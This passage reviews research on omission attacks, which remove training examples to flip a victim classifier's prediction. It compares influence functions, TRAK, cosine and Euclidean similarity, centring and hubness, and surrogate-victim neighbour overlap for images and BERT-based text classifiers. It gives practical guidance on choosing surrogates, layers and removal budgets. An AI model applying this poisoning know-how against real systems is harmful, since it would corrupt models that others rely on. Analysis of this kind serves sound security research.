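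For a model with two classes and only one adjustable layer, each gradient is the example's embedding multiplied by its residual, the predicted probability minus the true value of 0 or 1. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses this decomposition to relate its own score to influence functions. If e stands for the residual and φ for the embedding, the estimate becomes:

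$$\Delta L_t \approx \frac{1}{n}\, e_t\, e_i\; \varphi_t^{\top} H^{-1} \varphi_i$$

The final factor is a kind of similarity between the embeddings, so nearness contributes to influence, but the residuals matter too. Suppose the target input is a frog and the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, a residual of −0.1. Training images A and B are also frogs. A has a dot product of 0.9 with the target, and the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.99 for it. B has a dot product of 0.5 with the target, and the model gives "frog" a probability of only 0.7. Leaving out H and n, A's influence is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.0009, and B's is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.015. B has about 17 times as much influence as A, although a ranking by similarity would put A first.

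The signs also explain why ranking within one class helps. Two frogs have residuals of the same sign, so their product is positive, whereas a frog and a ship have residuals of opposite signs, so removing a ship close to the target strengthens the frog label. Cosine similarity on embeddings does not use labels or residuals. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes a similar objection to similarity methods in general, that they lack both a connection to what would happen after a removal and a notion of harmful examples.

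The formula describes small changes around one trained model, and a deep network that trains all its layers can respond differently. The formula also treats each removal separately, so it misses redundancy. Suppose the training set contains 40 nearly identical photographs of the target's frog and the attacker removes 30 of them. The victim still trains on the other ten and may learn much the same thing. All 40 are close to the target, but none matters much while the others remain. This could partly explain why removing up to 20 neighbours made so little difference in Yadav and Chaudhuri's tests, and why so many targets in the removal experiments needed hundreds of removals.

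### Text classifiers

Yang and colleagues give examples of influential training texts that have little in common with the text they affect. A model that grades school essays gave a story about a brave cyclist less than an A, but removing one training essay about the mood of a memoir would have raised the grade to an A. In another example, a model classified a favourable film review as negative, and removing one hostile review from the training data corrected this. The two reviews shared the words "sex" and "drugs" but little else. Predictions that depend on a single example are probably already close to the decision boundary, so almost any change in the data may be enough to flip them. Even so, a similarity search would have been unlikely to rank the memoir essay first.

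Yang and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on five two-class tasks, representing the texts either as word counts or as embeddings from the language model BERT. They used influence functions to search for sets of training examples that would flip a prediction if removed, then checked each set by retraining without it. The success rate depended heavily on the task. With word counts, retraining flipped 91% of predictions about the sentiment of tweets, 78% for film reviews and only 11% for essays. With BERT embeddings, the figures were 68%, 72% and 8%.

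On the film reviews, they also compared influence functions with rankings by cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and dot product. They removed between 50 and 3,000 of the 6,920 training reviews and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The probabilities moved furthest when they chose reviews using a version of influence functions they had adapted to predictions. The comparison favours influence functions, because the approximation they rely on works well for this kind of victim model. Still, even for a simple linear classifier, removing the nearest reviews did not change the predictions most.

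### Newer attribution methods

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* contains the closest recent test of the attack's ranking. The experiment removed training examples with the same label as the target, retrained from scratch and recorded whether the prediction became wrong. One of the rankings used to choose which examples to remove was cosine similarity in the network's last layer. The others included TRAK (a modern form of influence functions) and a new method that picks examples by how much information about the target would be lost without them.

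On CIFAR-10, with 100 targets and 200 to 1,200 removals, the new method flipped more predictions than cosine similarity at every number of removals, and TRAK came close to the new method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the new method beat all the others, by a margin that grew with the number of removals. On a text task with BERT, influence functions did best when few examples were removed. Cosine similarity did not lead on any of the three. The new method selects examples one at a time and accounts for those already chosen, so it should waste fewer removals on near-copies. But it also uses gradients rather than embeddings, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from avoiding redundancy.

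The same work tested cosine similarity on CIFAR-10 after adding a small black-and-white patch to 1% of the training images and changing their labels, so that each class had 50 such images. For test images with the patch, cosine similarity placed 98.5% of the relevant patched images among its top 50, compared with 5.8% for influence functions and 0.9% for TRAK. The patched images almost certainly caused the predictions, and they all shared a feature that the network had learned to recognise. Similarity can thus be an excellent guide when influential examples have something distinctive in common, but ordinary photographs have no marker like this patch.

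In *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution in language models, similarity between internal representations also beat gradient methods that need more computation on some tasks. Those tasks involve detecting certain training examples or selecting useful ones. They do not measure how removing training examples changes a prediction, so they provide little evidence about the attack.

Similarity predicts influence less well in retraining tests on language models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trained a model on each of 100 random subsets of the data and compared the actual losses with each attribution method's predictions. The predictions of existing similarity methods correlated only weakly with the actual losses. An embedding trained for attribution did best, ahead of a strong gradient method. This suggests that distance between vectors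 can predict influence, but that an embedding made for another purpose may not place the influential examples nearby.

Singla and colleagues had seen a similar weakness on images. When they tried to predict the margins of networks trained on random subsets, their ranking reached a correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.22 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.56 for the full datamodels. This matters less to an attacker, because predicting the effect of a random subset requires good estimates for both helpful and harmful examples, while the attacker only needs to find some of the most helpful ones.

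Gradient methods are not a perfect standard either. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Training-data rankings from different kinds of methods, such as gradient-based and embedding-based ones, agreed little. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain without the chosen examples, so their results don't show which ranking is right. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, found that gradients in language models reflect the format of an answer more than the task. Pairs of benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while the same benchmark in two different formats had a similarity of about zero.

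A model's output can also depend on more training data than an omission attack could remove. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) studied image generators and removed between 1% and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images for each generated image. The measured effect grew with the number of images removed and seemed to level off only beyond 3%, or 1,500 images. Generating an image requires much finer detail than choosing one of ten labels, so a classifier may well depend on fewer examples.

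### Support sizes and the attack's budget

According to the datamodel estimates, slightly under half of the CIFAR-10 test images have a support within the attack's square-root limit of 223 removals. Many predictions are therefore fragile enough for an omission attack if the attacker knows which images to remove. Identifying those images required training 300,000 networks, which would take a machine with eight fast graphics processors about a week at the speed that Ilyas and colleagues report.

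An attacker who relies on nearness can expect much less. Even the improved ranking of Singla and colleagues flipped only 23% of predictions with fewer than 500 removals, counting a flip to any wrong label. Its success rate at 223 removals cannot be higher and is probably well below that. Relabelling needed far fewer examples. Changing 35 labels, less than a sixth of the budget, flipped half of the predictions.

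On ImageNet, the same rule allows about 1,130 removals, and the predictions for more than half of the 30 test images flipped after fewer than 130. An ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training images, so an attacker could remove most of a single class, compared with about 4.5% of a class on CIFAR-10.

The text classifiers of Yang and colleagues were harder to attack within this limit. For the film reviews, the limit would be 83 removals, but the sets they found averaged 151 reviews with word counts and 303 with BERT embeddings. The average exceeded the limit in all five tasks, although many individual predictions needed only tens of removals. These predictions are difficult to identify in advance. Less confident predictions tended to need fewer removals, but Yang and colleagues also found many confident predictions that could be overturned by removing a relatively small set.

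## What cosine similarity measures and why it is used

The attack needs a measure of distance, and Barash and colleagues tell the attacker to pick one that suits the data, "such as Euclidean or Cosine". They use cosine similarity on CIFAR-10, but their main text does not explain why or compare cosine with any other distance on that task. The arguments and evidence for cosine come from other uses of embeddings.

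### How cosine relates to Euclidean distance

For the target input's embedding u and a training example's embedding v, the squared Euclidean distance expands to:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u, v)$$

If both vectors have length one, this becomes:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

If an attacker divides every embedding by its length, the Euclidean distance between two embeddings falls as their cosine similarity rises, so searching by either measure ranks the examples in the same order. This is why Sitawarin and Wagner can write their attack in terms of Euclidean distance, although the deep nearest-neighbour classifier they test uses cosine similarity.

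The rankings can differ only when the embeddings have different lengths. In the earlier example with four cats and two dogs, the target input's embedding was (1, 0). The last column of this table shows the cosines after centring, a step explained below.

| Example | Label | Length | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | cat | 2.01 | 0.995 | 1.020 | 0.378 |
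| b | cat | 1.04 | 0.958 | 0.300 | 0.997 |
| e | dog | 1.12 | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.864 |
| c | cat | 0.58 | 0.857 | 0.583 | 0.418 |
| d | cat | 1.41 | 0.707 | 1.000 | −0.991 |
| f | dog | 1.04 | 0.287 | 1.221 | −0.609 |

Euclidean distance ranks the examples in the order b, e, c, d, a, f. Example a is first by cosine similarity but fifth by Euclidean distance, because its embedding points in almost the same direction as the target's but is twice as long.

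An attacker who can remove two examples and uses Euclidean distance removes the cats b and c instead of a and b. A victim model that assigns the label of the nearest example by Euclidean distance then predicts "dog", as the attacker wants. A victim model that uses cosine similarity still predicts "cat" because example a remains. Removing a and b works against both models here, but with other data, the Euclidean choice could be the one that works against both.

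The examples nearest to a target by Euclidean distance lie in a ball around it, while the nearest by cosine similarity lie in a cone that starts at zero and includes vectors of any length. Barash and colleagues support their attack with a theorem in which the attacker removes examples without the wanted label from a ball around the target input. This geometry fits the cosine version of the attack only if one first scales all the embeddings to the same length.

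### Reasons for choosing cosine

The best argument for using cosine similarity with a supervised network is that the embedding's direction largely determines the predicted label. The final layer computes each class's score as the dot product of the embedding with that class's weights, plus a constant. Without the constants, doubling the embedding would double every score, so the same class would still score highest, but its lead over the others would double. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The embedding's length therefore mostly affects the network's confidence. This argument applies to GoogLeNet, which ends in such a layer, but only for the classes it learned and only approximately, because of the constants.

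An image's contrast may also affect the length of its embedding. If a network's layers only multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero, doubling every input value doubles the embedding, apart from the effect of any constants the layers add. Two photographs of the same frog at different contrast could then have embeddings that differ more in length than in direction.

In text, a word's frequency can affect its embedding, and cosine similarity doesn't remove this effect by ignoring length. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared pairs of uses of the same word with the same meaning. Their cosine similarity was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. At that rate, it would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common, even if the meanings matched equally well.

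Cosine is also used because many embedding models are trained with it. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) lists the image methods SimCLR and MoCo, the image-and-text model CLIP, and the sentence-transformers family of text models. GoogLeNet is not one of these, so this reason does not apply to the CIFAR-10 attack. The reason can be weak even for models trained with cosine, because people often take the embedding from an earlier layer than the one compared in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 by comparing the 128-number outputs of its last layer, then searched for neighbours using the 512-number outputs of the layer before.

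Cosine similarity also ignores scale, which is an advantage over Euclidean distance only when the scale varies from one input to another. Multiplying all the embeddings by the same constant changes neither the cosine ranking nor the Euclidean one. Suppose instead that the target photograph has unusually high contrast, so that its embedding is (2, 0) rather than (1, 0). The cosines stay the same, but example a moves from fifth to first by Euclidean distance.

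Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance differ little in speed. Sun and colleagues ran their search with Faiss, a standard library, using Euclidean distance on vectors scaled to length one. They note that modern approximate methods can search billions of images in milliseconds.

These attacks may use cosine similarity simply because it is customary. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) calls it the most common measure for comparing embeddings.

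### What the length can reveal

Ignoring length also discards information that could help the attacker. In the influence formula for a model with one adjustable layer, if training examples' embeddings point the same way, their influence is proportional to embedding length, other things being equal. But a longer embedding often goes with a more confident prediction, which leaves a smaller residual and so reduces influence. Cosine similarity ignores both effects, and which is larger depends on the victim.

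Sun and colleagues used nearest neighbours for a different task, detecting images unlike anything in the training data. Familiar images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so length carried information. Scaling every embedding to length one still cut the rate at which the method mistook unfamiliar images for familiar ones by 61%.

An embedding's length can be informative and still distort distances, because short vectors are close to everything else near zero. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) demonstrates this with a related distance that allows for correlations between features. Halving the length of unfamiliar images' embeddings in one network made the method accept all of them as familiar. Some other image networks worked well without length normalisation, so an attacker can't assume normalisation will help with every surrogate. If length is informative, the attacker could use it as a separate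 score instead of mixing it into the distance.

### Shared offsets and centring

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings at the origin, so it depends on where the origin is. Adding 10 to both numbers in every embedding of the cat and dog example leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged but raises every cosine with the target above 0.996, including that of example f, which was 0.287. The attack uses only the order of the cosines, and this changes too, with example a falling from first to third, behind b and e.

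GoogLeNet's embeddings have an offset of this kind. Its layers replace negative numbers with zero before the final averaging, so none of an embedding's 1,024 numbers can be negative. The angle between two embeddings therefore can't exceed 90 degrees, and the average embedding is far from zero.

Centring removes the offset. The attacker subtracts the average training embedding from every embedding, including the target's, and then computes the cosines. In the example the average is (0.97, 0.55), and the order becomes b, e, c, a, f, d. Example a drops to fourth, so the attacker would now remove b and c. Adding 10 to everything beforehand does not change this result. But centring leaves example e, which lies very close to the average, with an embedding only 0.06 long, so a tiny change in the data could make it point in almost any direction.

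Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *SimpleShot*, measured how centring embeddings and scaling them to length one affect classification. They trained networks on photographs from 64 classes with an ordinary supervised objective, then used the embeddings to classify images from 20 other classes. Each trial used five of those classes, with one labelled image of each, and the classifier gave each new image the class of the nearest labelled one. With a ResNet-18, accuracy was 56.1% using Euclidean distance on the unmodified embeddings, 60.2% after scaling, and 62.9% after centring and then scaling. Euclidean distance between vectors of length one gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, so the first two results are a direct comparison of Euclidean distance with cosine similarity.

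This is fairly close to the attacker's situation, because GoogLeNet is also a supervised network applied to images outside its training task. The gains shrank with more data. When the classifier had five labelled images per class and compared each input with their average, the three figures were 78.6%, 79.9% and 80.0%. With five images per class, centring made the results slightly worse for some other networks. Scaling alone made no difference for a network that Wang and colleagues trained with Euclidean distance, which suggests that the best measure depends on how the surrogate was trained.

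### Hubs

In data with many dimensions, some examples, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, also describes antihubs, which are never among the nearest neighbours of any other example.

Hubs arise because examples near the average are close to nearly everything. In many dimensions, the directions from the average to two random examples tend to be nearly at right angles. If the examples are at distances r and s from the average, the squared distance between them is therefore roughly r² + s². For an input 10 units from the average, an example that is also 10 units from the average is about 14.1 units away, while an example only 8 units from the average is about 12.8 units away. The second example is closer to most other inputs for the same reason. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique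 for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls this effect spatial centrality.

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that when data form several clusters, examples near the centre of a cluster tend to become its hubs. It also cites an argument that hubness depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of values needed to describe how the examples vary. Embeddings of 1,024 numbers each may therefore produce fewer hubs than their length suggests.

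In an omission attack, a hub near the top of the list may have no special connection to the target input. It may just be a typical frog, and the victim may have plenty of other typical frogs to learn from, so omitting it would waste part of the attacker's budget. This weakness is plausible, but classification experiments are only indirect evidence for it.

Cosine alone does not remove hubs. In *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023), Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that hubs disappear when the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere, because the average is then zero and no region is denser than another. GoogLeNet's embeddings contain no negative numbers, so even after scaling they occupy only one part of the sphere. An even spread would also destroy the grouping by class that makes neighbours useful, so Trosten and colleagues designed a method that balances evenness against keeping similar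 images together. The method reduced hubs and improved classification from a few labelled images.

Besides centring, the other family of remedies is scaling, which adjusts the similarities to make neighbour relations more symmetric. Scaling methods work better than centring in searches that match text with images, according to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025). An attacker could apply a simple version by subtracting each example's average similarity to other images from its similarity to the target. Suppose one frog image has a cosine of 0.90 with the target and an average of 0.85 with other images, while a second has 0.88 and 0.60. Plain cosine ranks the first higher, but after the subtraction the scores are 0.05 and 0.28, so the second ranks higher.

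### Arbitrary scaling during training

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied matrix factorisation, which recommends items such as films by giving each user and each item a vector and predicting a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first number in every film's vector by 10 and dividing the first number in every user's vector by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the films' vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Doing the same with the second number instead gives −0.98. If nothing in the training favours one of these versions, the similarity of the two films is arbitrary.

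Steck and colleagues show that this can happen when training uses a common penalty on large values in the product of the user and item matrices. In an extreme case, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable scalings of the same model produced very different patterns of similarity. Another common penalty, applied to the user and item matrices separately, rules out such rescaling and gives unique cosines, but whether these are the best measure of similarity is an open question.

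The proof covers only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. GoogLeNet can be rescaled in a similar way. If an earlier layer made one of the 1,024 numbers ten times as large for every image, and the final layer divided its weights for that number by ten, the class scores would stay the same but the cosines between images would change. Training that penalises large weights favours some of these scalings over others, but not because they give similar images similar directions.

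Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity. If training keeps every vector at length one, the freedom to rescale disappears. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors after training does not fix the problem, and that it remains in deep networks trained without this constraint. Bouhsine's defence of cosine therefore applies to models trained with it, but not to GoogLeNet. Switching to Euclidean distance would not help, because stretching one of the numbers in each vector distorts those distances too.

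How much this matters depends on the scalings that real training produces. Cosine similarity evidently still carries some information under those scalings, since the nearest training image by cosine usually had the network's predicted label in Yadav and Chaudhuri's test on CIFAR-10.

### Direct comparisons

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the dot product as ways to find training examples that explain a prediction. They used six datasets of images, text and tables. For each of 500 test inputs, they found the nearest training example and checked whether its class matched the model's prediction. They repeated this ten times with newly trained models.

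In a harder version, they merged the classes at random into two groups and trained models to tell only the groups apart. They then checked whether each input's nearest example came from the same original class, such as whether a cat's nearest neighbour was another cat and not just another member of its group. The table shows the share of inputs that passed when similarity was measured at the layer before the output.

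| Test | Cosine | Euclidean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, average over datasets and models | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.579 |
| Same class, CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same class, CIFAR-10, small network | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| All ten nearest in the same class, CIFAR-10, small network | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Same original class after merging, average | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.284 |
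| Same original class after merging, CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Cosine beat Euclidean distance by less than one percentage point on average, far less than the variation between datasets. The dot product did much worse because it increases with vector length. In the cat and dog example, a dog at (5, 10) would have a dot product of 5 with the target, compared with 2 for example a, even though it points 63 degrees away from the target. On two text datasets, however, the dot product found an example of the right class slightly more often than the other two measures.

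With MobileNetV2, all three measures found an image of the right class every time, but cosine similarity found the right original class within the merged groups for only 32% of inputs, compared with about 20% for picking at random from the correct group. Changing the distance measure therefore did not make up for the last layer's weakness at telling apart images within a class.

The choice of layer made more difference. When Hanawa and colleagues joined the outputs of all of MobileNetV2's hidden layers into one vector, cosine similarity passed the merged-class test for 71% of inputs and Euclidean distance for 49%. An attacker who uses several surrogate layers therefore has a stronger reason to choose cosine than one who uses only the last. Cosine similarity between gradients did best overall in these tests, but computing it requires more than embeddings.

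A matching class makes a training example a plausible explanation for a prediction, but does not prove that the prediction depended on it. In removal experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, switching from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity made little difference.

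## Why another model's neighbours can stand in for the victim's

The surrogate and the victim compute different embeddings, often of different lengths, but the attacker never compares a surrogate's vector with a victim's. The attack only requires both models to place roughly the same training examples near the target input.

Two embeddings can differ in every number and still rank the examples identically. If Q is a rotation and a is a positive number, then:

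$$\cos(aQu,\, aQv) = \frac{a^2\, u^{\top} Q^{\top} Q\, v}{a\|u\| \; a\|v\|} = \cos(u, v)$$

Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix and drops out. In the cat and dog example, turning every vector by 90 degrees moves the target from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and example a from (2, 0.2) to (−0.2, 2). Their cosine is still 0.995, and the attacker still removes a and b.

Shifting the origin can change the ranking, as adding 10 to every number did in that example. So can stretching some dimensions more than others. Suppose the target is (1, 1) and two training examples are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their cosines with the target are 0.949 and 0.894. Tripling the second number in every vector changes the cosines to 0.965 and 0.978, so the example that was originally (1, 3) is now nearest.

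Under some conditions, the embeddings of separately trained models differ only by a rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves this for models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. The proof assumes that both kinds of data depict the same world, and that the pairs each model learns to match relate the same states of that world. Supervised classifiers like GoogLeNet don't learn from such pairs, so the proof doesn't cover them, and how well their neighbours match another network's has to be tested by experiment.

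### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two models, list the m training examples nearest to the target input in each and count how many are on both lists. If S is the surrogate's list and V is the victim's, the overlap is:

$$\text{overlap}(t) = \frac{|S_m(t) \cap V_m(t)|}{m}$$

The average over many inputs gives a score between 0 and 1 for the pair of models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this score with lists of ten. The score ignores the order within each list, which suits an omission attack because the attacker removes the whole list.

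Suppose the surrogate's ten nearest neighbours and the victim's ten have four examples in common, an overlap of 0.4. Removing the surrogate's ten then removes only four of the victim's. If the victim's ten were all cats and it classifies by a vote among the five nearest examples, five of the six remaining cats fill the vote and the answer is still "cat".

An attacker who can remove more examples depends less on the surrogate and victim ranking neighbours identically. With 223 removals, the attacker can remove all ten of the victim's nearest examples if they all appear among the surrogate's 223 nearest. The overlap between the two models' top-ten lists may therefore understate how many of the victim's closest examples such an attacker would remove.

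Unrelated embeddings also share a few neighbours by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for lists of m neighbours among n examples, the expected overlap is m/(n − 1), whatever the embeddings' dimension. For lists of ten among 1,024 examples, that is just under 0.01.

### Measured overlap

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks shared more neighbours with each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision model found the nearest pictures to each picture, and the language model found the nearest captions to its caption. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap score reached only 0.16.

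"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses these results and earlier work to propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is mostly noise or a real difference.

Gröger and colleagues tested whether the trend was an artefact of model size. Wider embeddings inflate some similarity measures, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for both, they recomputed the scores after shuffling which caption belonged to which picture. One affected measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities that two models assign to every pair of inputs. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded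 that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances. The attack only needs the models to agree on which items are close.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious criticism in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbours only because nothing closer is available. When they searched millions of pictures instead of 1,024, the overlap between the neighbours picked by image and text models almost disappeared. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, also found far more agreement within one kind of data than between images and text.

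| Models compared | Examples searched | List length | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 1,024 | 10 | up to 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Two vision models, best pair of layers | 1,024 | 10 | 0.538 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two sizes of one vision model | up to 1 million | 1 | 0.35–0.45 | Koepke and colleagues |
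| Pairs of vision models, 1 image per class | 1,000 | 10 | 0.48–0.68 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Pairs of vision models, 20 images per class | 20,000 | 10 | 0.73–0.82 | Koepke and colleagues |

The rows for pairs of vision models most closely resemble the attack on CIFAR-10. When there are no other images of the same class to choose from, two vision models share about five to seven of their ten nearest images, so about three to five of the surrogate's choices are not on the victim's list. These figures are probably optimistic for an attacker, because researchers usually search for the best-matching pair of layers, which requires access to both models.

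Overlap is higher with 20 images per class partly because there are few candidates. Koepke and colleagues explain that every model's list of neighbours then consists of images from the same class. Each image has only 19 others in its class, so two random selections of ten would share about five. With 5,000 images per class, as in the full CIFAR-10, two such selections would almost never share an image.

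The main dispute over the hypothesis is about whether vision and language models agree, so it has little bearing on an attack on images alone. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the two kinds of model agree even on subtle distinctions of meaning. Koepke and colleagues find that they share broad categories but order items differently within them, and that the overlap levels off for recent language models as their results on reasoning tests improve. Herbst and colleagues still found a clear trend when the captions were accurate and detailed. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), such conclusions are hard to compare because the studies differ in the strength of their measures, the numbers of samples and neighbours, and the layers compared.

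### Choosing a surrogate

The attacker can choose the surrogate's architecture, its training data, the layer that supplies the embedding and whether the training used labels.

Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour lists overlapped most between vision models of the same family and least between different families or when one model was small. An attacker who expects the victim to be a ResNet should therefore probably use another ResNet. If the victim could be any of several common networks, the attacker can download them all, measure how much their neighbour lists overlap and pick the network with the highest average overlap with the others.

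The training data may matter less. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small trained connecting layer. The combined network still performed well when one part was trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. But the connecting layer can correct for shifts and uneven stretches of the embedding space, which can change cosine similarities, so two networks can be compatible in this sense and still have different neighbours. Attackers also usually take embeddings from the later layers, which Lenc and Vedaldi found less interchangeable than the early ones.

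The last layer is the usual choice, but it may not be the best. In the comparisons by Herbst and colleagues, the final layers never gave the highest overlap, and sometimes gave much lower overlap than other layers. An attacker can't see the victim's layers, but could look for the surrogate layer that agrees best with several other public networks. Compressing the embedding might also help. When Herbst and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation, which accounted for 40% of the variance, the overlap between images and text stayed the same or rose slightly for most models.

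In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the similarity of two models' features predicts whether an attack will transfer between them. Using five image networks trained on ImageNet, they built a low-dimensional map from one network's feature vectors, placed another's on it and measured how far apart the two sets were. Similarity on the map had a correlation of 0.56 with the success of attacks that alter the input, explaining roughly a third of the variation. The method would underrate some good surrogates for an omission attack. If the victim's vectors were a rotated copy of the surrogate's, they could land far away on the map even though every input had the same neighbours.

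In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose that defenders use CKA to choose both similar and dissimilar surrogates, then test a model with attacks from each. They cite earlier measurements in which most pairs of convolutional image networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57, and suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They also deal with altered inputs, and they report no experiments. For an omission attack, neighbour overlap would be a better criterion, because CKA also counts distances between unrelated images and, as Gröger and colleagues showed, rises with embedding width.

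### How supervised training compresses a class

Training with labels can teach a network to ignore differences within a class. For example, the network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging the feature that all frogs share, which makes the differences between frogs small in comparison.

Suppose the first number in an embedding measures how frog-like an image is and the second holds everything else. The target is a frog at (10, 0.1), two training frogs A and B are at (10, 0.2) and (10, −0.1), and a ship is at (0.1, 10). The ship's cosine with the target is 0.02, while A's is 0.99995 and B's is 0.9998, so A ranks narrowly ahead of B. If another training run put A at (10, 0.4), its cosine would fall to 0.99955 and B would rank first. Two networks can therefore label every image correctly and still differ in which frogs they place closest to the target.

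In the worst case, the two networks order the 5,000 CIFAR-10 frogs in unrelated ways, and their lists of 223 frogs would share only about ten.

A result from Huh and colleagues fits this explanation. CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, overlapped more with language models than the other vision models did, but the overlap fell after CLIP was trained further to classify ImageNet photographs. This training may have compressed the classes, though it may also have removed other information that captions contain.

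A surrogate trained without labels avoids this compression, but a supervised victim still compresses its own classes. The surrogate can't reproduce the order of frogs in the victim's last layer, because that order is partly accidental. This may not matter much, because embeddings trained without labels were the better guide in the removal experiments of Singla and colleagues, even though the victims were supervised. That result suggests that the victim's final neighbour list is not the best one to imitate.

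### A victim trained from scratch

The attack is easiest to justify when the victim's embedding exists before training images are removed. This was probably true in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Barash and colleagues. Their victims were pre-trained networks that then learned the ten classes from 250 images of each, an approach called transfer learning. In its simplest form, only the last layer learns from the new images, so removing some of them leaves the embedding unchanged. The surrogate's neighbours can then be compared with a fixed list of the victim's. The victims and GoogLeNet also came from public libraries, whose networks have usually learned from ImageNet, and this probably made their neighbours more alike.

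If the victim trains all its layers from scratch, its list of the target's nearest neighbours doesn't exist yet when the attacker chooses the examples, because the network learns its features later from the data that remain. Removing 223 frog images from CIFAR-10 leaves 4,777, enough for the network to learn almost the same general features of frogs. It may then place the target among the remaining frogs, much as Shafahi and colleagues' network moved a doctored image back to its own class when they retrained every layer.

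The attacker then has to assume instead that the same training examples affect the target's label whichever network learns from them. There is some evidence for this, since Singla and colleagues' embedding ranking remained useful when they switched the victim to MobileNetV2.

### Data influence in small and large models

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changes to the training data affect small and large models in the same way. They trained language models on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. The correlation was strong even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. With models of 40 million parameters, it was much weaker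 on two question-answering tests.

These experiments changed whole datasets, whereas an omission attack removes a few examples. In a second set of experiments, closer to that case, Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK, the gradient method, to score the influence of individual training images in ResNets of different widths. They then used the scores to predict how the largest network's loss would vary when it trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 with scores from the largest network itself and 0.19 with scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the predictions became much worse only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest. The training images with the highest and lowest scores for a given test image were also largely the same across network sizes.

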